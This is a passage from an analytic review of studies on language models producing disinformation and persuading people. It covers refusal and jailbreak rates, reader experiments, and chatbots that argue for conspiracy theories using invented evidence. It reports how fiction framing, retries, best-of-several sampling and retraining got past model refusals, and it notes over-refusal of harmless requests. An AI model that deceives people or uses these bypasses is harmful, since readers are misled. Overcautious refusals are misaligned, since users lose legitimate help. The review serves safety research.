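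They ran this sequence 50 times on each of seven systems, two from DeepSeek and five that ran on OpenAI's models. The systems produced the statement at the first request in 126 of the 350 sequences (36%), after a jailbreak in 174 (50%), and never in 50 (14%). Jailbreaks therefore succeeded in 78% of the 224 sequences in which the system refused the first request.

The extra rounds also reversed the ranking. On direct requests, DeepSeek-R1 complied 24% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 28%, compared with 38% for GPT-4o with reasoning switched on, which the researchers used through Copilot. After all four rounds, R1 had complied in 98% of cases and V3 in 100%, compared with 70% for the Copilot version. The DeepSeek models stopped refusing almost entirely as soon as the researchers mentioned fiction.

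These percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat. The researchers used one claim for each of 14 medical specialties, so the 50 cases repeat a small set of claims. Some claims, such as coffee being bad for the heart, have no clear right answer, and a model that argues for one of them has not obviously written disinformation. The output was also uneven in quality. The researchers checked 600 references supplied by the models, and 336 did not exist, so a reader who looked them up would have had good reason to doubt the text.

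### Models that hardly refuse at all

Williams and colleagues tested election disinformation without adversarial prompting. Their dataset, DisElect, contains 2,200 requests for material that a British disinformation campaign could use. Half concern false voting information for particular towns, and half concern claims about named members of parliament (MPs), for example that an MP has misused campaign funds. The requests cover a whole campaign, including news articles, profiles for fake accounts, and those accounts' posts and replies.

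The researchers put the requests to 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the answers into refusals, evasive answers, incoherent answers and compliance. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of requests in any part of the test. Across all the models, the refusal rate was 12.4% for claims about MPs and 6.8% for voting information. The older models often failed to produce anything useful, mostly because they lacked the ability. The five oldest gave 83.5% of all the evasive and incoherent answers.

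Most of the newer models, then, usually wrote election disinformation when asked. Estimates of very rare failures become useful only once a model refuses nearly every such request.

Models comply partly because the requests look harmless. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the material seems bland on its own and is not always misleading. Of the 1,100 requests in each half, 100 ask only for a short profile of an invented resident of some town. A model trained on millions of pages about vaccines can recognise the myth that they cause autism, but it may not know when a particular town votes. To refuse to write about a wrong date, it would have to know the right one or be suspicious of election news in general. The high compliance rates are therefore less surprising, but they are no less useful to a campaigner, who can divide an operation into small requests that each look innocent.

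The three models that refused most were much more likely to refuse when the request called for a right-wing voice than a left-wing one. They also refused more often to write about female MPs than male ones, and more often about Labour MPs than Conservatives. An operator can use such patterns to choose requests that the models are less likely to refuse. The researchers themselves chose the MP whose name had drawn the fewest refusals when they prepared texts for a later experiment on readers.

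A model that refused to discuss elections would not write disinformation about them, but it would be useless to someone who wants to know how to vote. *Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests, and Williams and colleagues measured it with 50 ordinary questions about policies and elections. Their summary concludes that the few models that refused malicious requests also refused harmless ones, but their detailed results are more encouraging. Of the three models that refused malicious requests most often, Llama 2 and Gemma also refused harmless questions, while Gemini 1.0 Pro answered all of them. With only 50 questions, that result rules out over-refusal rates above about 6%, but not lower ones. Some models also declined harmless questions because they lacked up-to-date information, which is reasonable.

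The health studies did not include harmless requests, so they cannot show whether a perfect score of zero out of 90 reflects good judgement or excessive caution. A chatbot that refused everything would have scored the same. When Menz and colleagues tried role-play on Claude 2 in 2023, it answered that it could not take on fictional characters. That blocks one kind of jailbreak, but if Claude 2 applied this rule generally, it would also have refused novelists who wanted help with dialogue.

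### How the scoring changes the ranking

Researchers disagree about how to count a response in which a chatbot writes the whole false article and adds a line at the end saying it is fiction.

| Study | Treatment of a false text with a disclaimer | Answers per prompt | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modi | Not disinformation | 1 | Two researchers |
| Vinay and colleagues | Disinformation | 100 | Two researchers |
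| Leite and colleagues | A separate category | 3 | A Gemma model |
| Schlicht | Disinformation, but one point less harmful | 1 | The author, helped by GPT-4o |

Whether a test counts text with a disclaimer as disinformation can change its result completely. In September 2023, ChatGPT added a disclaimer to 37 of the 40 cancer posts, advising that the text was fictional or that readers should check with a doctor. Menz and colleagues counted all 40 as disinformation. Under Modi's rule, the count could fall as low as three, depending on how many of the disclaimers clearly said that the content was false. The disclaimers came after the references, where a user who wanted to deceive the public could easily find and delete them, so a test of deliberate misuse should count such texts as failures. Modi's rule fits better when the concern is a reader who sees the chatbot's answer unedited.

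Broken output raises a similar problem. Leite and colleagues calculated their main compliance rates after removing texts that stopped mid-sentence or switched to the wrong language. By this measure, Vicuna, a small open model, complied with 93.7% of the requests that described a reader, and GPT-4o looked safer at 87.7%. But 30% of Vicuna's texts were broken. If those count as failures to comply, Vicuna's rate drops to about 66%, while GPT-4o's drops only to 86% and it moves from fifth most compliant of the eight models to second. Excluding broken texts is better for judging a model's willingness to comply, while counting them as failures is better for judging its usefulness to a propagandist.

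The model used as a judge can also mislabel answers. Williams and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels by hand and found that it caught 98% of the real refusals, but about one in six of the answers it labelled as refusals were not refusals. The true refusal rates were therefore probably a little lower than the reported ones. Leite and colleagues used a Gemma model as the judge, which was also one of the eight models they were testing. It was more accurate on English texts than on Portuguese ones, so small differences between languages are hard to trust.

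A compliance rate also treats every false text as equally bad. Schlicht tried to correct this by scoring the harm of each text from zero to four. A text got one point for making the false claim, another if it had no disclaimer, and one each for naming a well-known person or organisation that the request had not mentioned. Refusals and accurate answers scored zero. Expected harm is then the probability $p$ of getting disinformation multiplied by the average harm $H$ of the disinformation:

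$$E = p \times H$$

| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate ($p$) | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Average harm of the false texts ($H$) | 2.94 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Expected harm ($E$) | 2.03 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Copilot complied less often than Gemini, but the two had the same expected harm because Gemini's texts were milder. On health claims, Gemini and GPT-4o both complied 65% of the time, but Gemini's expected harm was 1.23 and GPT-4o's was 1.73.

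Weighting by severity makes sense, since a false story that quotes a real hospital is more useful to a propagandist than one full of made-up names, but the weights are arbitrary. If the false claim were worth two points instead of one, Copilot would again be ahead of Gemini, with an expected harm of about 1.00 against 1.07. Schlicht also scored the texts alone, starting from scores suggested by GPT-4o and changing about a quarter of them. The tie for first place could therefore change, but GPT-4o's last place is fairly safe because its expected harm is nearly three times as high as the others'.

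Taking one answer per prompt can also mislead because it doesn't show how often a model complies when users retry. For example, one model might always comply with 15% of prompts and never with the rest, while another has a 10% chance of complying with any prompt on each attempt. With one answer per prompt, the second model looks safer because it complies with about 10% of prompts, compared with 15% for the first. If the user tries every prompt ten times, the first model still complies with 15% of them, but the second complies at least once with about 65%.

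Yang and colleagues kept only the first answer to each prompt because a doctor would normally rely on it. That is sensible for the diagnostic tasks that made up most of their study, but a propagandist has reason to ask again. Menz and colleagues pointed out that resubmitting the request would easily have overcome Bard's and Llama 2's few refusals in 2023. Repeated sampling exposed failures in the models that Angell and colleagues tested, so Modi's 90 single answers don't show how ChatGPT or Claude would have responded to the same request on the hundredth try.

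## Experiments on how convincing readers find the text

Experimenters have shown model-written text to thousands of people to test whether it convinces them, which compliance rates do not measure. They measured whether readers found the text credible, thought a human wrote it, or changed their beliefs after reading it, and the same text can produce sharply different results on these measures. For example, readers rated news stories by GPT-2 about as credible as a real newspaper article, but the stories barely affected their political views.

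### News stories by GPT-2

Those stories come from *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, for which Kreps, McCain and Brundage ran three experiments in 2019. They used versions of GPT-2 with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. In the first experiment, about 1,500 people each read one story about a North Korean ship that the US had seized. Some read the original *New York Times* article, and others read a version that GPT-2 had continued from the first sentence or two. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports that readers found the smallest model's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger models' stories credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article.

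The researchers had picked these stories by hand, rejecting any with bad grammar, obvious factual errors or a sudden change of subject, such as a shift to Easter cakes. The methods appendix gives two examples of mistakes they meant to filter out, a congressman who chairs a nonexistent committee and a claim that "DPRK" is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father, but both appear in the stories listed as shown to readers of the smallest model's output. On average, about two thirds of those readers found the stories credible. In a later experiment, some participants noticed inaccuracies or missing sources and still called the story credible because it sounded plausible.

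The stories in the third experiment were not selected by hand. A short program removed advertising and unfinished sentences, and about 600 people each read a different story. The smallest model did clearly worse than the other two, but the researchers found no significant difference between the ratings for the 774-million-parameter and 1.5-billion-parameter models. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports that the largest model's advantage was mostly in its best stories rather than its average ones. With about 200 readers per model, a difference limited to a few excellent stories is easy to miss, but it matters to anyone who publishes only the best. Williams and colleagues describe the ratings as those of the best outputs, which is true only of the first two experiments.

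The second experiment examined political views. Its 1,506 participants each read a story about a caravan of Central American migrants, based on an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing outlet. They saw either the original, GPT-2's continuation (the best of 20), or the same continuation under a warning that it might be false. Readers' party affected how credible they found the story, but reading it did little to change their views on policy. Republicans supported a wall on the Mexican border and Democrats opposed it, whichever version they had read.

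This result is only weak evidence that text from a language model cannot persuade readers. GPT-2's text continued a news report rather than arguing for a position, and most Americans already had firm opinions about the wall. CSET's survey used GPT-3's arguments about less familiar policies and did find a change in opinion.

Kreps and colleagues also concluded that people largely cannot distinguish the model's text from human writing. However, they inferred this from similar credibility ratings and never asked readers who had written the story, so the finding is about credibility.

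### True or false, human or machine?

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked 697 participants in an online quiz to judge separately whether tweets were true and whether a person or an AI had written them. The quiz drew on 220 tweets about subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. GPT-3 wrote half of the tweets, and the other half came from Twitter. Half of the tweets in each group were true.

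Participants failed to recognise 11% of GPT-3's false tweets as false, compared with 8% of the human-written ones. That is over a third more errors, but only three more per hundred readings. The gap was four times as large for true tweets, where participants recognised 84% of GPT-3's as true and 72% of the human-written ones. The researchers suggest that GPT-3's tweets were easier to read, which would help with both true and false messages.

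People taking a quiz about disinformation are probably more suspicious than people scrolling through a feed, so false tweets by both GPT-3 and humans might deceive more readers in real life. The quiz also left out GPT-3 tweets that didn't do what the researchers had asked. GPT-3 fulfilled 99 of 101 requests for accurate tweets but only 80 of 102 requests for disinformation. The chance that a request for disinformation produced a false tweet that fooled a given reader was therefore about 0.78 × 0.11, or 8.6%, only slightly above the 8% for human tweets. But an operator can discard a failed tweet in seconds, so the 11% is a better guide to what would reach the public.

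The participants did no better than chance at telling human tweets from GPT-3's, labelling 63% of both as human. They seem to have realised that they were guessing, since their confidence that they could recognise a machine's text fell from 2.7 to 1.7 on a five-point scale by the end of the quiz.

Williams and colleagues ran a larger test of whether people could tell if a person or a machine had written a text, with 2,340 British participants and all 13 models from their refusal tests. Each participant judged texts from one model mixed with an equal number written by another research team.

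For nine of the 13 models, participants labelled more than half of the texts as human. The researchers describe such text as indiscernible from human writing, but the fair comparison is with the human texts in the same experiment, not with 50%. Readers who label 55% of a model's texts and 65% of the human texts as human can still tell the two apart to some extent. On average, only two models' texts were labelled human more often than the human texts were: Llama 3's, at 62%, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's, at 59%.

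Even these two did not necessarily write more naturally than people do. Participants probably expected about half of the texts to come from a machine. If so, each machine text they accepted as human made them more likely to judge a human text machine-written. The rates at which they judged machine texts and human texts to be human were strongly negatively correlated (−0.92).

The false claims about an MP passed as human more easily than the false date for local elections in London, which the researchers showed only to Londoners. Across the models, when the texts used a right-wing voice, participants labelled 48% of those about the MP and 44% of those about the election date as human. Neither Llama 3 nor Gemini beat the human writers on the election date. This is mildly reassuring, since a wrong date can directly make people miss the vote, but an operator could add local detail by hand.

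Llama 2 and Gemma got low average scores for sounding human partly because they sometimes refused the request, and a refusal is obviously machine-written. Without the refusals, both would have been among the most human-sounding models.

How convincing readers found the text also varied widely within each model's output. Readers labelled 19% of Llama 3's texts "human" at least three quarters of the time, but every model also produced some texts that most readers recognised as machine-written. An operator who could identify the most convincing texts would have much better material than the 62% average suggests. Williams and colleagues did not select texts for quality or try to improve them with adversarial prompts, so their results are a baseline for what a determined operator could do.

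### GPT-3 against real propaganda

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) measured readers' belief in propaganda claims and examined the effect of selecting among the model's outputs. They started with six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably linked to Iran or Russia, and summarized the main claim of each in a sentence. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall, and another was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Several of the claims are false or debatable.

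GPT-3 then wrote three articles on each topic from a short excerpt of the original, with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. The researchers discarded outputs only if they were too short or too long. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person said how much they agreed with four of the claims without reading about them, then read an article on each of the other two topics and said how much they agreed with those claims.

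| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without off-message articles | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 with an edited prompt, all articles | 46.4% |
| GPT-3 with an edited prompt, best of three | 52.7% |

The real propaganda raised agreement by 23 percentage points, and GPT-3's unselected articles raised it by 19. Most of GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the original on the same topic, but a few were much less so and pulled the average down.

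Two of the 18 articles never made the intended claim. Removing them raised the average by 2.1 points, to 45.6%, which was no longer significantly different from the real propaganda. To make that much difference, the two must have scored about 19 points lower than the others on their topics. That is nearly the whole effect of an article that did make the claim, so these two persuaded almost nobody of it. An operator can find such articles without any skill at propaganda, just by checking whether each one makes the claim.

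The researchers also simulated an operator fluent in English by giving GPT-3 their own plain statement of the claim instead of the excerpt and improving the writing in the example articles. This raised agreement to 46.4% without any selection. Choosing the best of the three articles on each topic raised it to 52.7%, which was higher than for the real propaganda.

With the edited prompt, GPT-3 worked from the sentence that readers were later asked about, while the original propagandist may have been trying to make a different point. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour GPT-3, but respond that readers found its articles at least as trustworthy and well written as the originals. That is good evidence about the quality of the articles, but it does not remove GPT-3's advantage on the question about belief.

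Only 38.7% of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy, but it still nearly doubled agreement with its claims. An experiment that measured only trust would have underestimated how persuasive these articles were.

These large changes are consistent with the tiny ones that Kreps and colleagues found. Both studies included the border wall, but Kreps and colleagues asked whether people wanted it, while Goldstein and colleagues asked whether Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for it. Few readers would have had an opinion about the Saudi money, and someone can accept that claim from a single article without changing their mind about the wall. As in CSET's survey, people answered soon after reading, so the effect may not have lasted.

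### Why the best of three beats the average

A die roll averages 3.5, but the highest of three rolls averages almost 5, even though the dice are the same. Similarly, choosing the best of a model's drafts gives better text on average without improving the model.

Suppose that the persuasiveness of articles on one topic follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how much the articles vary. The expected score of the best of three is then

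$$\mu + 0.85\,\sigma$$

The multiplier is 1.54 for the best of ten articles and 2.51 for the best of 100. The gain keeps growing as the number of articles increases, but more and more slowly. The gain also depends on $\sigma$, so selection helps most with an inconsistent model and not at all with one that always writes the same article.

In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, the best of three texts scored 6.3 points above the average for the edited prompt. The highest of three normally distributed scores is, on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation would be about 7.4 points. Some of that variation is chance, because the researchers chose each best text using the same survey answers they reported as its score.

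When an experiment selects the highest-scoring of several articles, that article may have scored highest partly because the people who happened to read it were more inclined to agree. Its score then overstates how well it would do with new readers, an effect that statisticians call the winner's curse. The same thing happens with dice. The highest of three dice averages almost 5, but if someone rolls that die again, it averages 3.5, because it was highest only by luck.

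Even if each prompt's three articles on a topic had been equally persuasive, the highest-scoring ones would have beaten the average by roughly two points through chance. This estimate assumes that the researchers spread the readers evenly. The 8,221 people read two articles each, and there were 42 articles (six originals and 18 from each of the two prompts), so each article would have had about 390 readers. The standard error of its agreement score, which is the typical error due to chance, would then have been about 2.5 points.

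The articles varied much more than that, so most of the gain is probably real. The share of the variance that is due to real differences between articles is

$$\frac{7.4^2-2.5^2}{7.4^2}\approx 0.89$$

Multiplying the 6.3-point gain by 0.89 gives 5.6 points, so the winning articles would probably score about 52% with new readers instead of 52.7%. This estimate assumes a bell curve and an even split of readers. It would have been safer to choose the winners using half of the respondents and score them using the other half.

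The comparison also calls for caution because 52.7% is for the best of three GPT-3 articles, while 47.4% is an average over propaganda articles that were not selected this way. A human propagandist who wrote three articles on each topic and kept the best would probably improve too, so GPT-3's main advantage here is that the two rejected drafts cost almost nothing.

Without a survey, an operator would have to choose the best draft using their own judgment or, as Goldstein and colleagues also suggest, pay a crowd to choose. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the expected gain is proportional to the correlation between the scores given by whoever judges the drafts and the effect on readers. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 gets half of the possible gain on average, and one with a correlation of zero does no better than picking at random.

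### Do unusual prompts make the text better?

Refusal tests show that adversarial prompting can get a model to comply, but they don't measure whether it makes the text more convincing. In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, editing the prompt raised agreement by 2.9 points, from 43.5% to 46.4%, but dropping the two off-message articles had already raised it to 45.6%. The edited prompt may have helped mainly by keeping GPT-3 on the subject. Chance could also explain the difference. Agreement varied by about seven points between articles on the same topic, so two batches of 18 articles from the same prompt would often differ by two or three points.

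An experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, summarised by Williams and colleagues, also suggests that staying on topic matters a lot. It compared persuasive messages from 24 models and found that larger models were only marginally more persuasive, because they were more coherent and kept to the topic better. If that explains most of the difference in persuasiveness between small and large models, a cleverer prompt may not add much once the model is already doing the task.

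Two papers from October 2026 compared prompts more directly, with apparently opposite results. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee et al., 2026) mainly studied whether AI systems act on false notices, but it also tested ways of asking for misleading stories. Four models wrote 10,794 texts about elections, health, finance, education and public services. Some prompts only asked for a confident false story, some added an example, and some told the model to plan the story step by step. GPT-4o-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model, scored how credible each text would seem to an average reader, from zero to one, and judged whether people would be likely to share it. The researchers kept texts that scored at least 0.6 for credibility and seemed likely to be shared.

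The elaborate prompts made little difference. Based on the judge's scores, the researchers kept 76.5% of the texts from prompts with an example and 74.1% of those from step-by-step prompts, and plain requests did about as well. Average credibility was 0.79 with an example and 0.85 with step-by-step prompts, and the researchers describe the score for plain requests as similar to the 0.85. As the requested slant went from mild to openly manipulative, average credibility fell from 0.84 to 0.81, but the share of texts judged likely to spread rose from 76% to 79%.

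These results are weak evidence about misinformation, because most of the texts were true. A true story about a school budget, for example, may well seem credible however the model was prompted. Two people checked 150 of the texts that the researchers had kept and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, eight as misleading and none as verifiably false. When asked for false stories, the models had apparently written plausible and often vague ones, full of phrases like "some experts".

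The judge was also a poor substitute for readers. Two people rated how trustworthy 180 of the texts would seem, and their average rating had a correlation of only 0.22 with the judge's credibility score. The judge accepted 90% of texts that read like news reports, but only 45% of texts on the same topics and events that told the reader to do something. A prompt could therefore have made the texts noticeably more convincing to people without changing the judge's scores much.

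A correlation that low would also make the judge bad at selecting persuasive articles. If it predicted persuasion no better than it predicted those ratings, using it to choose the best of three articles in Goldstein and colleagues' experiment would have gained little more than one point, compared with about six for a perfect judge.

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found a clear benefit from adversarial instructions. They trained a classifier to tell true short personal stories from invented ones, and it was right 78% of the time. Llama 3.3 then rewrote stories that the classifier had confidently and correctly labelled. In one condition the researchers told the model to make an invented story sound true, and in the other they asked only for a paraphrase, without mentioning deception.

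On the first attempt, the classifier classified 53.8% of the invented stories as true after an adversarial rewrite, compared with 35.4% after a plain paraphrase. The paraphrase was needed as a control because the researchers had chosen stories about which the classifier was at least 80% confident, so almost any change was likely to lower that confidence. The adversarial instruction added 18.4 percentage points beyond the effect of paraphrasing.

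When Llama 3.3 had up to ten attempts and received the classifier's verdict after each one, it succeeded with 90.6% of the invented stories. People given the same task and feedback succeeded with 52.7%. Some of Llama's improvement came from selection, because each attempt produced another draft and the process stopped at the first success. The same classifier both selected the winning draft and scored it. Unlike a survey, it gives the same result each time for the same text, so its scores don't have the random variation that affected the best of three. But a rewrite could exploit a quirk of this one classifier and make no difference to a human reader.

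Llama was also good only at making stories sound true, which is enough for a propagandist. When the researchers asked it to make true stories sound invented, it succeeded 4.2% of the time, compared with 52.2% for people. In both tasks, it added detail and removed words about thinking, a style the classifier associated with truth. Pfründer and colleagues conclude that the model tends to sound truthful in general and has little understanding of what makes a lie sound like one.

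The two papers do not really conflict, because they compared different things. In *Beyond Belief*, the plain prompt already asked for a confident-sounding false story, and the other prompts asked for the same thing more elaborately. Pfründer and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for a truthful-sounding story with one that did not. Both results would make sense if telling a model what effect to aim for helps but elaborating further adds little. Neither paper tested whether readers believed false text more when it came from an adversarial prompt. To test this, experimenters would need to have a model write about the same false claim from plain and adversarial prompts, keep only the texts that make the claim, and compare how much each set changes readers' beliefs.

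## Experiments in which models argue for falsehoods in conversation

In a conversation, a model can answer the other person's objections, which an article cannot do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats on British political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Experiments with single articles may therefore understate how much a chatbot can mislead people when someone tells it to.

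### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued for the theory or against it. Participants could send up to ten messages, and the median conversation lasted five to ten minutes. Afterward, participants rated the theory again.

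Recruiting only unsure people makes the comparison fair. Believers and sceptics differ in many ways, so if a model persuaded one group more easily than the other, the difference might come from the people rather than the direction of the argument. An automated check classified 91% of the chosen theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing for a theory was usually arguing for a falsehood.

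The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to remove almost all refusals. The second used the standard GPT-4o. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third experiment, the standard model had to use only accurate claims.

| Model | People | Tried to argue for the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
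|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | 97% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 97% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 818 | 85% | 4.6 | 11.0 |

GPT-4o's safeguards made no measurable difference. When instructed to promote the theory, the standard model tried to do so as often as the retrained one, with no jailbreak needed. The 1.7-point gap between their effects could easily be due to chance.

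These experiments had no group that skipped the persuasive conversation. Costello and colleagues rely instead on earlier studies with the same method, in which people who talked to an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their minds.

### Many small shifts, fewer large ones

On average, the unrestricted model was about as good at arguing people into a theory as out of one, but large shifts in belief were more common when it argued against the theory. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory and in 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Small shifts were more common among people who heard arguments in favour, many of whom apparently decided that the theory might have some merit. A smaller number of people in the other group largely abandoned theirs.

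The rating scale may explain part of this difference. The average starting rating was about 55, so ratings could fall by 55 points on average but rise by only 45. Anyone who started above 60 could not have risen by 40 points. Still, Costello and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models in their fourth experiment.

For someone trying to create believers, the large shifts matter more than the mean. A person who goes from 50 to 64 is still unsure, but the 7% with large shifts amount to one person in 14. In an extreme case from the second experiment, a participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

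In the first experiment, despite the model's falsehoods, people who heard it argue for their theory rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than people who heard it argue against their theory did, and their trust in AI rose more. However, when the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions, people gave higher ratings to the models that argued against the theories. The advantage of arguing for a theory may therefore not hold for newer models.

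### An instruction to be accurate

Requiring accurate claims cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.55, while arguments against the theories stayed about as effective as before. In 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not do so. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. For the overall rise to be 4.55, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the other 85%:

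$$0.852 \times 7.8 - 0.148 \times 14.4 \approx 4.5$$

So about 4.1 points of the reduction came from weaker arguments and about 3.3 from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. Costello and colleagues write that the instruction worked "largely through increasing non-compliance", but by this estimate weaker arguments contributed slightly more. The split is rough, because the theories the model did not argue for were probably the hardest to defend.

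The researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment, so they did not randomly assign the accuracy instruction. Participants in the third experiment were also about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. That probably doesn't explain the result, since arguments against the theories moved both groups by similar amounts.

The researchers used another AI system with web access to check the model's claims and see whether it had followed the instruction. Without the instruction, 22.8% of the standard model's claims were false when it argued for a theory, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. With the instruction, the shares were 5.9% and 4.0%. An automated checker makes mistakes, but these are unlikely to explain the drop from 22.8% to 5.9%.

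Even without the instruction, most of the claims in favour of the theories were not false. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Misleading people with true statements is called *paltering*, and a fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little to correct. For example, governments have run secret experiments on their citizens, but that does not show that aircraft are spraying chemicals today.

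The instruction also works as a safeguard only if whoever sets up the chatbot includes it, and a propagandist would leave it out. A company could include it in a product, but users might override it. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) gave GPT-4o a standing instruction to be factual and not to produce propaganda, then asked it for propaganda anyway. Their classifier labelled 99% of the articles as propaganda, the same share as without the instruction.

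These results are compatible because Jose and colleagues measured manipulative style, and an article can be full of loaded language without containing a false statement. In their experiment, the user also asked for what the standing instruction prohibited, whereas a model can try to be both accurate and persuasive. They had more success with further training, which significantly reduced the propaganda that Llama 3.1 wrote. But further training can also remove safeguards, as it did for the model in Costello and colleagues' first experiment.

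### Four newer models

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The developers' default safeguards were on, and the instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when Costello and colleagues told the models to argue for the theory.

| Model | Tried to argue for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
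|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

In 62.5% of these conversations, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and in 15.6% it refused outright, so people believed the theory less afterwards. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly resists such instructions. Claude's result is a reason not to generalise from refusal tests, since an earlier Claude model had refused all 90 of Modi's requests for health disinformation.

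GPT-5.2's 21% compliance rate also comes from a single attempt per person. The researchers judged compliance from the model's first substantial reply, but an operator could generate several versions of that reply and choose which to send. If each attempt had an independent 21.4% chance of success, three attempts would produce a compliant reply about half the time and ten attempts 91% of the time. These figures would be lower if GPT-5.2 never complies for certain theories.

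A higher rate of false claims did not make a model more persuasive, since Claude raised belief more than Gemini did even though Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often. When the models argued against the theories, belief fell by 17.1 points with Claude, 18.5 with Grok and 25.3 with Gemini, so neither raising nor lowering belief was consistently easier.

### What people would post

People in the fourth experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Five AI models rated whether each post supported the theory. Among people who heard arguments against their theory, the share who would probably publish a supportive post fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish a critical one rose by 22.2 points.

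Arguments for the theories had much less effect on posting. The share who would publish a supportive post rose by 8.8 points after conversations with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but chance could explain each of these increases. With GPT-5.2, the share fell by 20.8 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, perhaps because spreading a falsehood could damage their reputation.

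The researchers report that arguing against a theory affected sharing 28 times as much as arguing for it. The ratio is that high mainly because GPT-5.2, when told to argue for the theory, pushed people the other way and cancelled out most of the other models' effect. When the researchers counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, the ratio was about three, which is a better guide to what a willing model would do. The posts were also imaginary, and a real campaign can publish through its own fake accounts instead of waiting for the people it has persuaded to share its claims.

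### Correction

For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected everyone who had heard arguments for a theory. They first told each person that the AI might have used false information. In a new conversation, GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving it 5.8 and 3.2 points lower than before people heard the arguments. The person whose belief in the aircraft theory had reached 99 finished at 10.

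The correction more than reversed the average rise in belief, but people who were misled and then corrected still ended up believing their theory more than those who had only heard arguments against it. Belief in the latter group fell by 12.1 points in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second, ending about six and ten points lower, respectively, than in the group that was misled first.

Conditions were also unusually good for the correction, which came within minutes, from a model that had the full transcript, and after an admission that the persuader might have lied. In real life, a fact-checker would rarely know what a chatbot had told someone in private.

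### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues examined the effects of prompting and training in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation.

The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a basic request to be persuasive. Appealing to the person's moral values and asking at length about their views before arguing both did worse than the basic request. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

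Training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. For the successful method, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.3 points on average for two open Llama models. It raised the smaller one's effect from about six points to about nine, making a model that can run on a laptop roughly as persuasive as the standard GPT-4o of August 2024.

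The same method added only 0.6 points for commercial models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think these models' replies may have varied less, leaving less to choose from.

Accuracy usually fell as persuasion rose. Overall, an automated checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. For GPT-4.5, the corresponding figures in one experiment were 56% and 70%. Choosing the most persuasive replies lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

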